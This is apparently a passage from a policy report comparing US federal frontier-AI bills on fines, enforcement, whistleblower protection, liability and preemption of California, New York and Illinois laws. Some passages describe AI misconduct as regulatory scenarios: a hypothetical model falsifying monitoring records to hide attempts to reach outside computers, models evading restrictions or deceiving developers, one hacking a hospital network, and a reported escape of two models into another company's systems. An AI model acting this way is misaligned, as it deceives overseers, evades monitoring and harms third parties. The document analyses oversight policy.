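But the laboratory wrote the promise and can change it. It has up to 30 days after a material change to publish a justification, so it could weaken the framework, release the model the next day and justify the change weeks later. The Commerce Department's minimum requirements for frameworks might prevent this if they covered the relevant risk. Congress could also require developers to publish a change 30 days before it took effect.

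King argues against writing technical standards into a statute because today's tests may soon be useless. This is a good objection to a bill that lists exact tests and scores, but it applies less to the SAFE AI Act, under which an agency would set the standards and could presumably revise them.

### Whether a license would protect large companies

Opponents of licensing argue that new companies can't afford a process that established ones can. If an evaluation cost $1 million, a laboratory with $2 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $3 million would spend a third.

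S. 5616 is open to this objection even though it creates no license. The start-up that fine-tuned a large model for legal work would have to run the government's evaluation before selling it, even if the original model had passed. Congress could fix this by exempting small modifications unless they add dangerous abilities or remove safeguards.

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act make the opposite claim for their bill. They argued in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that tying coverage to large investments would let smaller innovators build products instead of dealing with red tape. That is true of the frameworks and audits, but the emergency power covers frontier developers of any size, though it places no burden on them until the Secretary uses it. For the MONITOR Act, the effect would depend largely on whether every adapted version needed its own license or could rely on the original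 one.

Anthropic's attempt to narrow the blocking power is weak evidence against the opponents' argument. It suggests that at least one leading company sees the power as a threat, but a company can fear being blocked and still benefit from rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

### How much a review would slow releases

In the example under S. 5616, the laboratory had set aside three months for internal use and planned to release on March 1. It would have its answer by March 19, so a full review would delay the release by at most 18 days. A company that normally released a model two weeks after training would face a much longer delay. If the office has enough staff to review several models at the same time, these delays need not reduce the number released each year.

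Updates are a bigger problem, because developers change their models often and S. 5616 doesn't define when a changed model needs a new notice. If every update counted, a company that updated its model weekly would file 52 notices a year. If there were also a waiting period, a fix for a security flaw could take three months to reach users. The FRONTIER Act requires a new model report only after a "substantial modification", which is a better starting point, although its definition of that term needs work. A licensing law could also let developers release urgent safety fixes immediately, with review afterward.

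The SAFE AI Act would also require tests before internal use, so a delay could slow the company's research as well as its sales. Supporters who want to pace AI development would see this as a benefit, at least for the most capable models.

### What would happen to open-weight models

Open-weight publication is the hardest case, because a developer can't recall downloaded copies. A review of a model's safeguards alone can also be wrong, since users can fine-tune an open model to remove them. If officials tested the model after removing its safeguards, it would pass only if it lacked the dangerous ability altogether.

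S. 5616 expressly treats an open-source release as deployment and has no separate test for it. The office could therefore block open publication of frontier models with serious weapons capabilities. Weaker frontier models could still pass, and models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would need no review. S. 2938 also mentions open-source releases, but it sets no standard that a model must pass, so a developer that cooperated could publish any model. The licensing tiers proposed in April 2024 would have addressed open release most directly, by allowing it only for low-risk models.

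The FRONTIER Act would not stop developers from publishing model weights, and its emergency power would have little effect once they did. An emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would cover fine-tuned versions of the model, and usually later models trained on its outputs, but it would not bind someone who downloaded the weights and worked independently.

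The SAFE AI Act could discourage developers from publishing their models openly, even without a refusal. Hashim and colleagues report that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A developer can watch for such actions on its own servers but not on other people's computers. Its decision to publish might depend on whether it would still be liable after someone else had modified the model.

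As opponents of licensing correctly argue, a strict rule would fall mainly on American developers, because a foreign laboratory could publish its weights abroad and ignore an order from Washington. Domestic review could still be useful, since the first model with a new dangerous ability may well be American. A bill that otherwise relied on emergency orders could require a waiting period only before a developer published a frontier model's weights, when officials would have their last chance to stop the release.

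## Penalties and enforcement

If the hypothetical laboratory owed the government a report on March 1, 2029, and sent it 30 days late, the fine under S. 5616 would be at most $30 million. If the Energy Department had requested materials and the laboratory withheld them for the same 30 days, the fine under S. 2938 would be at least $30 million. Most of the other bills also set daily fines, but they differ on who imposes the fine and whether that official can choose a smaller amount.

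| Proposal | Breach | Who acts | Fine | Cost of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (2024) | Failing to comply with any provision or regulation | Under Secretary of Commerce; the Attorney General may also sue | Up to $1 million a day | At most $30 million |
| S. 2938 (2025) | Staying out of the testing program, withholding materials, or deploying anyway | Not stated | At least $1 million a day | At least $30 million |
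| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Breaking the frontier AI rules | Federal enforcement | Up to $1 million a day | At most $30 million |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (June 2026) | Breaking any reporting rule | Secretary of Commerce, after offering a hearing | Up to $2 million per violation per day | At most $60 million |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026), reports and audits | Breaking a reporting or auditing rule | Federal or state attorney general, in court | Up to $1 million per violation per day | At most $30 million |
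| FRONTIER Act (July 2026), registration | Working on a frontier model while unregistered | Federal or state attorney general, in court | $10,000 a day | $300,000 |
| Secure AI Development Act (July 2026) | Withholding a model from the National Security Agency | Attorney General, after notice and seven days to comply | At least $100,000 a day | At least $3 million, unless the company complies within the seven days |
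| SAFE AI Act (December 2026 draft) | Violating the act | Unclear | Civil penalties, amount unclear | Unclear |
| Revised FRONTIER Act; MONITOR Act | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### Maximum and minimum fines

U.S. Senate bill S. 5616 sets the same maximum fine for all violators, so a data center owner who forgot to report a site would face the same maximum as a developer that skipped a weapons test. The Under Secretary must fine anyone who fails to comply, but the bill sets no minimum and gives no guidance on the amount. One official could impose a $1,000 fine for a late report, and another could impose a $30 million fine for the same violation.

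S. 2938, the U.S. Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, sets a minimum fine but no maximum. It doesn't specify who would impose the fine or whether it is civil or criminal. Criminal statutes often use the bill's phrase "shall be fined", and if a court interpreted the fine as criminal, prosecutors would have to prove each violation beyond a reasonable doubt.

Rep. Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, a House bill, gives the most guidance on setting fines. The Secretary of Commerce would have to consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, how much the developer was to blame, the developer's record, and any good-faith effort to comply. But because the fine applies to each violation, the maximum could reach $200 million a day if a model tried to get around its restrictions 100 times during training and the developer reported none of the attempts.

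The fine for failing to register looks too small in the July text of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925 on LegiScan). The laboratory would pay $3.65 million in fines for a year off the register, about 1 percent of the cost of renting its chips for pre-training. The Attorney General might argue that the general maximum of $1 million a day also applies, but courts usually apply the more specific clause.

The clause that sets the act's fines for very large developers appears to contain a numbering mistake. Its list of punishable breaches includes the subsection that lets state attorneys general opt in to receive reports, even though that subsection places no duty on developers. The list omits the next subsection, which requires developers to keep audit records for five years. A company that destroyed those records early would break the law but might not owe a fine under this clause.

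Sen. Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would give companies a chance to avoid a fine. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a developer would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model at least 21 days before release. If a company failed to do so, the Attorney General would have to warn it and wait seven days before enforcing the law. This is fair to a company that made a mistake, but it would also let a company ignore the rule until the warning arrived.

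Fines under the Senate disclosure bill of September 2026 could be smaller still. Gold reported that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce it, and such laws usually use the commission's standard penalty, which was $53,088 per violation in 2025. If each day counted as a separate violation, the fine for 30 days would be about $1.6 million.

In a November announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, the SAFE AI Act's sponsors promised "civil penalties for violations" but gave no amounts. Sen. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Its fines are unclear, but under a licensing law, the regulator could also refuse the next license to a developer that had hidden a report, if it is allowed to consider past conduct.

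### Agencies, courts and state attorneys general

Under S. 5616 and Moran's bill, Commerce officials would impose fines themselves, which is quicker than suing but may not survive a legal challenge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not fine people for fraud through its own judges, because defendants in such cases have a right to a jury. A developer would probably make the same argument. Commerce could answer that failing to file a report breaches a regulatory duty with no close equivalent in the older law of fraud. Moran's bill offers a hearing before imposing a fine, while S. 5616 doesn't mention one.

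The FRONTIER Act would have the government seek fines in court. The U.S. Attorney General could sue, as could the attorney general of any state that had opted in to receive the reports (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). The 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley framework, published by the Office of Senator Blumenthal, had also suggested giving state attorneys general a role.

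State enforcement matters most when an administration doesn't want to act against a company. But a federal lawsuit would pause a state's case over the same violations, and the state could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore sue it, settle for a small sum, and argue that the settlement was binding. Congress could prevent this by requiring a judge to approve any settlement after hearing from the states.

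### Prison for defying an order

Both S. 5616 and the July FRONTIER Act would allow prison terms of up to 10 years, but only for people who defy a government decision. S. 5616 would apply this penalty to anyone who knowingly deploys a model that the Under Secretary has prohibited. The FRONTIER Act would apply it to anyone who willfully violates an emergency order or directs someone else to do so, such as an executive who tells engineers to keep a model running. It would also add a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation.

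The FRONTIER Act also sets a civil fine of up to $10 million a day for violating an emergency order. If the Attorney General showed that a company had violated an order or was about to, the court would have to order the company to comply. The company couldn't contest a final order in that case and would have to challenge it separately.

These penalties give developers an incentive to hide dangerous results. If a developer reported that its model could help a novice make a nerve agent, the government might order it to stop, and its executives could go to prison for refusing. If it hid the result, it would receive no such order and would risk only a daily fine under the bills for failing to report.

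Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is already a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. That would cover a report claiming that a model had passed a test it had failed. Prosecuting a company that files nothing is much harder. Congress could make it a crime to knowingly withhold a required report about a serious danger. Requiring proof of intent would keep people from going to prison for an honest mistake about a deadline.

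### How officials would find out

An agency can easily tell when a company misses a routine report, because it knows when the report is due. It can't predict when an incident report will be due, so if nobody outside the company knows that its model reached the internet, the agency has no reason to ask why it received no report.

Moran's bill gives investigators the strongest powers. The Commerce Department could inspect records, subpoena documents and witnesses, and investigate outside the United States. The bill generally bars using a developer's report against the developer, except to enforce the reporting requirement, so a late report could help prove that the developer missed the deadline.

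The FRONTIER Act relies more on auditors. The laboratory's yearly auditor could see any records it reasonably needed and would have to describe material departures from the safety framework, which must cover incident handling. The laboratory would have to send a redacted copy of the audit to the Under Secretary and the Attorney General within 30 days of receiving it. If the October connection counted as a loss of control and the auditor discovered it about six months after the reporting deadline, the maximum fine would be around $180 million.

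For very large developers, the licensed auditing organization would report directly to the Under Secretary at least every six months. It could also refer violations of the auditing rules to federal and state attorneys general, but the clause doesn't cover other violations. An organization that found an unreported theft of model weights could include it in its next assessment. The act doesn't expressly direct the organization to alert prosecutors, but one added sentence would do so.

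An auditor who visits once a year can miss that the log of an incident was deleted. If the incident also had no victim outside the company who could make it public, the government would probably learn of it only from an employee.

### Protection for employees

A laboratory engineer who knew about the October connection could report it to Commerce through the FRONTIER Act's confidential channel, which is open to the public. But the bill doesn't prohibit the laboratory from firing the engineer for reporting it. If only six people had seen the logs, the laboratory might easily guess who had made the report. S. 5616, S. 2938 and Moran's bill have no whistleblower protections either.

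The Great American AI Act draft included whistleblower protections, which the summary from Rep. Obernolte's office names in the heading of the subtitle on transparency and auditing. They would have covered employees across the industry, including those at companies below the operation threshold. Employees couldn't have signed the rights away in an employment contract or severance agreement, and the protections had no expiration date. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls them the draft's best-thought-out provision and criticizes the FRONTIER Act for leaving them out.

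California's law has narrower protections for employees. Mondaq's *California enacts SB 53 setting new standards for frontier AI safety disclosures* describes them as covering employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester would qualify, but an accountant who noticed that the company had paid a hacker to return stolen weights might not.

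Sen. Chuck Grassley introduced a separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and Obernolte sponsored the House version. Congress could attach it to any of the reporting bills.

Protection from dismissal may not be enough to get employees to come forward, since an employee who reports a frontier laboratory could lose friends, stock and any chance of working for its competitors. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. On a $30 million fine, that would be $3 million to $9 million. A similar reward for reporting AI developers would attract some weak claims, but with so few frontier developers, a small staff could sort through them.

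### Liability for harm under the SAFE AI Act

Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under liability, a company pays the people it harmed even if it filed every report on time, whereas a fine for failing to report goes to the government whether or not anyone was hurt.

If a laboratory's model broke into a hospital's network without being instructed to and caused $400 million in damage, the laboratory could owe the hospital that amount under the SAFE AI Act. If the laboratory also reported the incident 10 days late under a law with a maximum fine of $1 million a day, it could owe the government $10 million. Reporting on time would avoid the fine but would not reduce what the laboratory owed the hospital. If the model had entered the network without doing any damage, the laboratory could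 still be fined for reporting late, but the hospital would have little to claim.

The hospital could already sue under state law, and *Simple summary of AI safety laws* notes that damages come on top of the fines in state AI laws, which it considers small. But in an ordinary negligence case, the hospital would usually have to show that the laboratory failed to take reasonable care. That is difficult when the evidence is in the laboratory's training logs and there is little agreement on what careful training involves. The SAFE AI Act's rule sounds stricter, but it is unclear whether a developer could defend itself by proving that it had been careful.

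Whether the liability rule applies also depends on the word "unintended." An attack on a hospital that a model launches on its own is plainly unintended, but a model that follows a criminal's instructions does what its user intended, even if its developer never wanted it to. The nerve agent case would fall under the rule only if "unintended" means unintended by the developer and giving advice counts as an action against the eventual victims.

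The July FRONTIER Act would protect licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophic risk in a model they had assessed. A victim could sue an auditor only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. The hospital, with $400 million in damage but no injured patients, couldn't sue the auditor. Without some protection, few firms would risk bankruptcy to check a frontier model. But with this much protection, an auditor's main reason to be careful would be the fear of losing its license. Limiting damages instead would preserve more of the incentive.

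Liability gives a developer a reason to prevent dangers that no regulator has thought of. Khan called liability for severe harms the backstop in OpenAI's June proposal and its hardest part to pin down. But a company can't pay more than it has. A laboratory worth $50 billion would lose the same $50 billion whether it caused $100 billion in damage or $1 trillion, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the worst disasters. Reporting duties help here because officials can act before any damage occurs.

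### Whether daily fines would deter the largest developers

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*. That is about $185 million a day. The same $30 million fine would affect three companies very differently:

| Company | Revenue per day | Time needed to take in $30 million |
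|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $185 million | About 4 hours |
| Hypothetical laboratory, $2 billion over 36 months | $1.8 million | About 16 days |
| Start-up with $3 million a year | $8,200 | 10 years |

S. 5616 would let an official reduce the start-up's fine, but the fine under S. 2938 would bankrupt the company. A judge might block that fine because the Constitution forbids excessive fines, but the start-up would have to pay lawyers to challenge it.

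Comparing the fine with revenue understates its effect on Anthropic, because the company also has large costs. It had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, and a fine of $1 million a day for the whole quarter would have increased the loss by about 16 percent. Still, a company that can raise billions from investors could easily afford the fine.

A maximum fine of $1 million a day is enough to make companies file routine reports. The Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that its reporting rule would take each company roughly 330 hours a year. At $200 an hour, that work would cost $66,000 a year, so no sensible company would risk even one day's maximum fine to avoid it.

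The fine is too small to deter a developer from hiding a result when reporting it might stop a release. A large developer that hid the nerve agent result for a year would face a maximum fine of $365 million. If reporting the result would have cost it $600 million in profit, it would lose less by hiding the result, even if it was certain to be caught. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the expected fine would be only $36.5 million. The fine would grow the longer the company hid the result, but the government generally has five years to sue for a civil fine, which would limit the total to about $1.8 billion per hidden report.

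A company could also face lawsuits, lost customers or a court order, any of which could cost more than the fine. These risks would deter an established company with a reputation to protect more than one that was running out of money and needed a successful release.

Congress could tie the maximum fine to revenue instead. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue for developers of general-purpose models. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, that would be about $2 billion. A fine that size still wouldn't outweigh a $600 million gain if the chance of discovery were one in ten, because the expected fine would be about $200 million. If the chance were one in three, the expected fine would be about $680 million. A higher maximum would therefore work best alongside protection for employees who could expose the breach.

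## Whether a federal duty would replace state reporting laws

The hypothetical laboratory would have to report to state governments even if Congress never acted, because California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier AI. A federal law could leave those duties in place or override them (preemption).

Congress can set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which does not. The federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour is a floor, so California can require employers to pay at least $16.90. The federal law that has barred states from regulating airline fares since 1978 is a ceiling. California could demand incident reports within 24 hours if a federal 72-hour deadline were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

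### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, according to the think tank CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Illinois's SB 315 was awaiting the governor's signature in early June 2026, but by October the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted all three as enacted.

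| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Heavier duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Same | Same |
| Published documents | Safety framework; report on each new model | Same | Same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
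| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State officials |
| Ownership filings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Required for large developers |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Enacted |

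California's large developers must also send the emergency office regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured, so a developer would probably not have to report a theft if the thief had not yet used the weights. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the state laws and the June federal draft differ on this requirement of actual harm. SB 53's definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

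### What the state laws have produced so far

Only California's law has been in force long enough to judge. Its clearest effect is that companies have made public commitments that outsiders can hold them to. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this.

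Much less is known about incidents. The emergency office doesn't have to publish its first anonymized yearly summary of them until 2027. *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), treats the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules. It found that California still had to settle basic questions, including which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort the incident information they receive.

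Ziosi and colleagues also concluded that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. An incident in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped and got into another company's systems, supports that conclusion. The loss-of-control clause would probably not have required a report, because nobody was physically hurt.

The law has had more influence on other legislatures. New York and Illinois adopted similar frameworks, and federal drafters copied parts of California's text.

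### The three-year bar in the Great American AI Act draft

Under the June 2026 discussion draft, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. The draft defines development as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). States could keep laws of general applicability and laws on what happens once a model is deployed.

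The line between development and deployment is hard to apply. Suppose a state requires chatbots to refuse to give children advice on self-harm. The law regulates a product on sale, but the developer may have to comply by fine-tuning the model before release. The Future of Privacy Forum expected disputes over laws like this.

Incident reporting raises the same problem. SB 53 applies to a model before and after release, and a duty to report what a released model did looks like regulation of deployment. The sponsors evidently wanted to displace that duty anyway. Trahan's office said in a document quoted by Roll Call that the three state frontier laws would be "federalized", and the draft doesn't distinguish that term from preemption.

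According to the same document, two more California laws would be preempted at least in part. These are AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, on marking AI-generated content. Californians would lose the training-data summaries, and the federal model reports would not replace them because they concentrate on uses and risks.

The bar on state laws and the federal reporting and audit duties would all last three years. A state could presumably enforce its old law again afterward, but it couldn't pass a better one in the meantime. By the time the bar ended, more efficient training methods would probably have made the states' threshold of 10^26 operations badly outdated.

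### The narrower clause in the July FRONTIER Act

The sponsors spent seven weeks collecting comments and narrowed the preemption clause before introducing the FRONTIER Act, according to Capitol Releases. Lori Trahan's office describes the result as a bar on "new substantive obligations" for AI developers in three areas:

- transparency about catastrophic risks from frontier AI;
- third-party auditing and independent verification;
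- incident reporting.

The clause would preserve generally applicable laws, rules for those who deploy or use AI, laws protecting minors, and states' rules for their own purchases and use of AI. So California could probably still refuse to buy a model from a company that wouldn't share its test results with the state.

The word "new" probably refers to any duty beyond the federal ones, since the office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. But it could also mean that states may keep the duties they already impose. Congress should settle this in the text, because otherwise a developer might stop reporting to California and a court might later rule that it was still required to report.

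A preemption clause limited to three subjects would leave much state law in force. AB 2013 would probably survive, since a summary of training data isn't a disclosure about catastrophic risk. SB 53's whistleblower protection would probably survive too, which matters because the July bill has none. The clause also doesn't cover state licensing of frontier models, so a state might be able to forbid a model's release even though it couldn't require a safety report. However, a court could well decide that such a license interfered with the federal scheme.

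### Bills that leave state laws in force

Hashim and colleagues reported on December 4 that the revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act don't preempt stronger state laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's November announcement, and her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said it left room for Utah and other states to write their own safeguards. Most of that bill would take effect after 18 months, so state laws would also apply until then.

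S. 5616 and S. 2938 do not appear to address state law. When a federal law is silent on this, courts ask whether a company can obey both laws and whether the state's law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. California's SB 53 would probably survive both tests, because a developer could report to California and still give the Energy Department its weights or send test results to the Commerce Department. If the Energy Department classified a finding that a state wanted published, federal secrecy rules would override the state's law.

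According to Stan, the Senate negotiators' draft of September 2026 would override state AI laws, but it was unclear how many because the text had not been published. Critics of Anthropic's draft say it would also limit what states could do about catastrophic risk.

### One California report under each bill

Suppose Congress had enacted one of these bills in January 2027. The hypothetical laboratory is based in California and earned more than $500 million in 2028. At noon on Monday, January 8, 2029, its engineers discover that their new model has been falsifying the records that the laboratory's monitoring program reads. The model did this during ordinary work for the laboratory's researchers, to hide repeated attempts to reach outside computers. The engineers conclude that this behavior has materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

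| Federal law in force | Report to California | Report to the federal government |
|---|---|---|
| None | By January 23 | None |
| Great American AI Act draft | Probably displaced until January 2030 | Possibly none |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Displaced, if the clause reaches existing laws | To Commerce by noon on January 11 |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, SAFE AI Act or MONITOR Act | By January 23, assuming the bill leaves SB 53 in place | Depends on the final text |
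| S. 5616 | By January 23 | No incident report |
| S. 2938 | By January 23 | Only if the Energy Department asks |

The June draft would leave the worst gap in reporting. Its definition of a critical safety incident omits models that deceive their developers, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted. Unless the deception also counted as a loss of control, a developer could stop reporting it to California without having to report it to the federal government. The July bill closed this gap by adding deception to the federal list of incidents.

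Under the July bill, California's emergency office would no longer receive its own report, but the state's attorney general could opt in to receive the federal one and could sue if the laboratory missed the deadline. The state would keep some power to enforce the rules but could no longer change them.

If a federal law set minimum reporting requirements and left state laws in place, a developer might still need to write only one report. California's SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's, even if the federal rule doesn't require a copy to go to California. A developer could then declare that it would follow the federal rule instead.

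### The argument for one national rule

Obernolte and Trahan argued in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published by Bloomberg Government, that "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines". A model trained in California can help someone in Ohio attack a hospital in Texas. People in all three states have an interest in how the developer tested the model, but only Californians elect the legislature that wrote SB 53.

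The argument for replacing state laws is strongest for rules that control a model's release. If California required a 30-day wait, a developer would have to delay the model everywhere or keep it from the state's roughly 39 million people. The strictest large state could therefore set the schedule for the country. Reporting rules have much less of this effect, because a developer can send a document to California and still release its model in Ohio.

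The second concern is that states could impose conflicting duties. MeriTalk reported that Rep. Erin Houchin warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". So far, three state frontier laws exist, and they resemble one another. CSIS compared six state bills, including those three, with international and industry frameworks and found the same four elements in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The reporting deadlines differ, but a developer can meet them all by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 hours when someone's life is in imminent danger.

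Definitions could diverge as more states legislate. Michigan and Massachusetts had bills pending in mid-2026, and CSIS warned that small disagreements over definitions and scope had often blocked legislation. Audits are the most likely source of real duplication. If Michigan required an audit and did not accept one done under Illinois's rules, a developer would have to pay for two examinations of the same records.

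The cost of paperwork is by itself a weak argument for replacing state reporting laws with a federal duty. If each state's reports cost as much to prepare as those in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, about $66,000 a year, a developer would spend about $200,000 a year on three states and $3.3 million on all fifty. The laboratory spends roughly $2.7 billion a year on AI, so fifty sets of reports would add about 0.1 percent to that spending.

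Security is a better reason to centralize reporting. A report on how a thief stole a model's weights could help the next thief, and each state office that holds a copy is another place to steal it from. Federal officials can also compare the report with classified intelligence that most state employees can't see. Congress could address this without a ceiling by letting developers send the sensitive details only to the federal agency and send the states a shorter notice.

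The Trump administration has pressed for uniformity too, mostly because it sees state rules as holding back American companies. CSIS describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. But an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork from other states, which suggests that a law like SB 53 wouldn't fail merely because most of the companies' customers live outside the state.

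### The argument for leaving states free to go further

States have moved faster than Congress. California went from a vetoed bill to a law in effect in about 15 months, while Congress has enacted no comparable law since the first Senate framework in September 2023. In June 2026, more than 200 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove preemption from the Obernolte–Trahan plan. They warned that a freeze on state laws would hamper them while AI was advancing quickly, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

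The states have also tried different approaches to outside evaluation. California and New York considered requiring it but dropped the idea, and Illinois then made audits compulsory. The June federal draft went further, with licensed auditors and assessments every six months. If Congress had imposed a ceiling based on SB 53 in late 2025, Illinois couldn't have tried mandatory audits. CSIS argues that letting state frameworks develop could speed up a national law by giving Congress a proven model, although the states' record so far is too short to prove much.

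Critics worry most that a weak federal law would block better state laws. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the present floor into "a federal ceiling". In September, his organization and its co-signers asked the Senate for a strong federal floor that states could add to. Charlie Bullock of LawAI wants Congress to legislate and considered the June draft the best federal framework yet, but judged it harmful on balance because it would preempt state laws.

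The missing deception clause supports these critics, but a federal ceiling isn't always weaker than the state laws it replaces. The July FRONTIER Act would give California faster incident reports, a duty to report stolen weights before anyone is hurt, and emergency powers that SB 53 lacks. Experts disagree about whether even the June draft's fines are heavier than the states'. IAPP's *A view from DC* described the draft's fine of $1 million a day as far heavier than the state penalties, which it read as capped at $1 million to $3 million in total. The Future of Privacy Forum thought the draft's fines might be lighter, because the state laws don't clearly limit the penalty for a continuing breach to $1 million a day.

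Even a good federal ceiling, which stops states from going further, will become outdated. All three state laws and the July bill set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 needed fewer. If the federal law were only a floor, California could lower its threshold next year. Under the July bill, it couldn't extend these duties to smaller models, and the federal official in charge could only raise the threshold, so lowering it would take an act of Congress.

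A floor therefore seems the better choice for reporting, with a common form to remove most of the duplication. Congress could require states to accept the federal report for any information it already contains, while letting them ask for more. If a bill could pass only with a ceiling, Congress could limit the damage by displacing each state duty only once an equivalent federal duty was in force, and by letting states act again if the Commerce Department failed to update its thresholds on time.

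## Why none of the bills has passed

The dispute over state laws is the most visible obstacle to a federal reporting duty, but it can't be the only one. S. 5616 and S. 2938 don't appear to affect state law, and neither is known to have made it out of committee.

### How far each bill got

Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced S. 5616 in the U.S. Senate on December 19, 2024, 15 days before the 118th Congress ended. The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day, and the Senate record shows no further action on it.

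A bill that clears a committee can still lapse, as S. 3312 did. The bill, from John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, would have made companies report to the Commerce Department on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, rather than on frontier models. The committee approved it on July 31, 2024, according to Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024*. Maria Cantwell, then the committee's chair, formally sent it to the full Senate on December 18. The text she sent, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024), had four sponsors from each party, but the bill never received a floor vote.

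Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 on September 29, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the same committee. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on the committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). In June the referral was still the latest recorded action on the bill. By September its sponsors were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

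In the House, Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill to displace state AI laws. Bullock reports that Lori Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in April 2026. Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, had 45 sections, including some on labor-market data and school lessons about AI. On July 23 they filed the FRONTIER Act, which covered only frontier AI. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists three sponsors from each party. As of September 9, LegiScan showed no action after the bill's referral to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees.

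House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Saxena also mentioned a measure with transparency, incident-reporting and outside-audit rules for developers of advanced AI, which matches the FRONTIER Act. It is unclear whether a committee had approved that act by then, or which bills made up the 11.

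### Three weeks in September 2026

In early September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. For a few days a law seemed close. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Thune, Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were negotiating the bill, which built on S. 3312.

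A day later, Semafor's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) still called it the most likely route to action that year but predicted difficulties. Cantwell, now the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the negotiations and had posted her concerns on social media.

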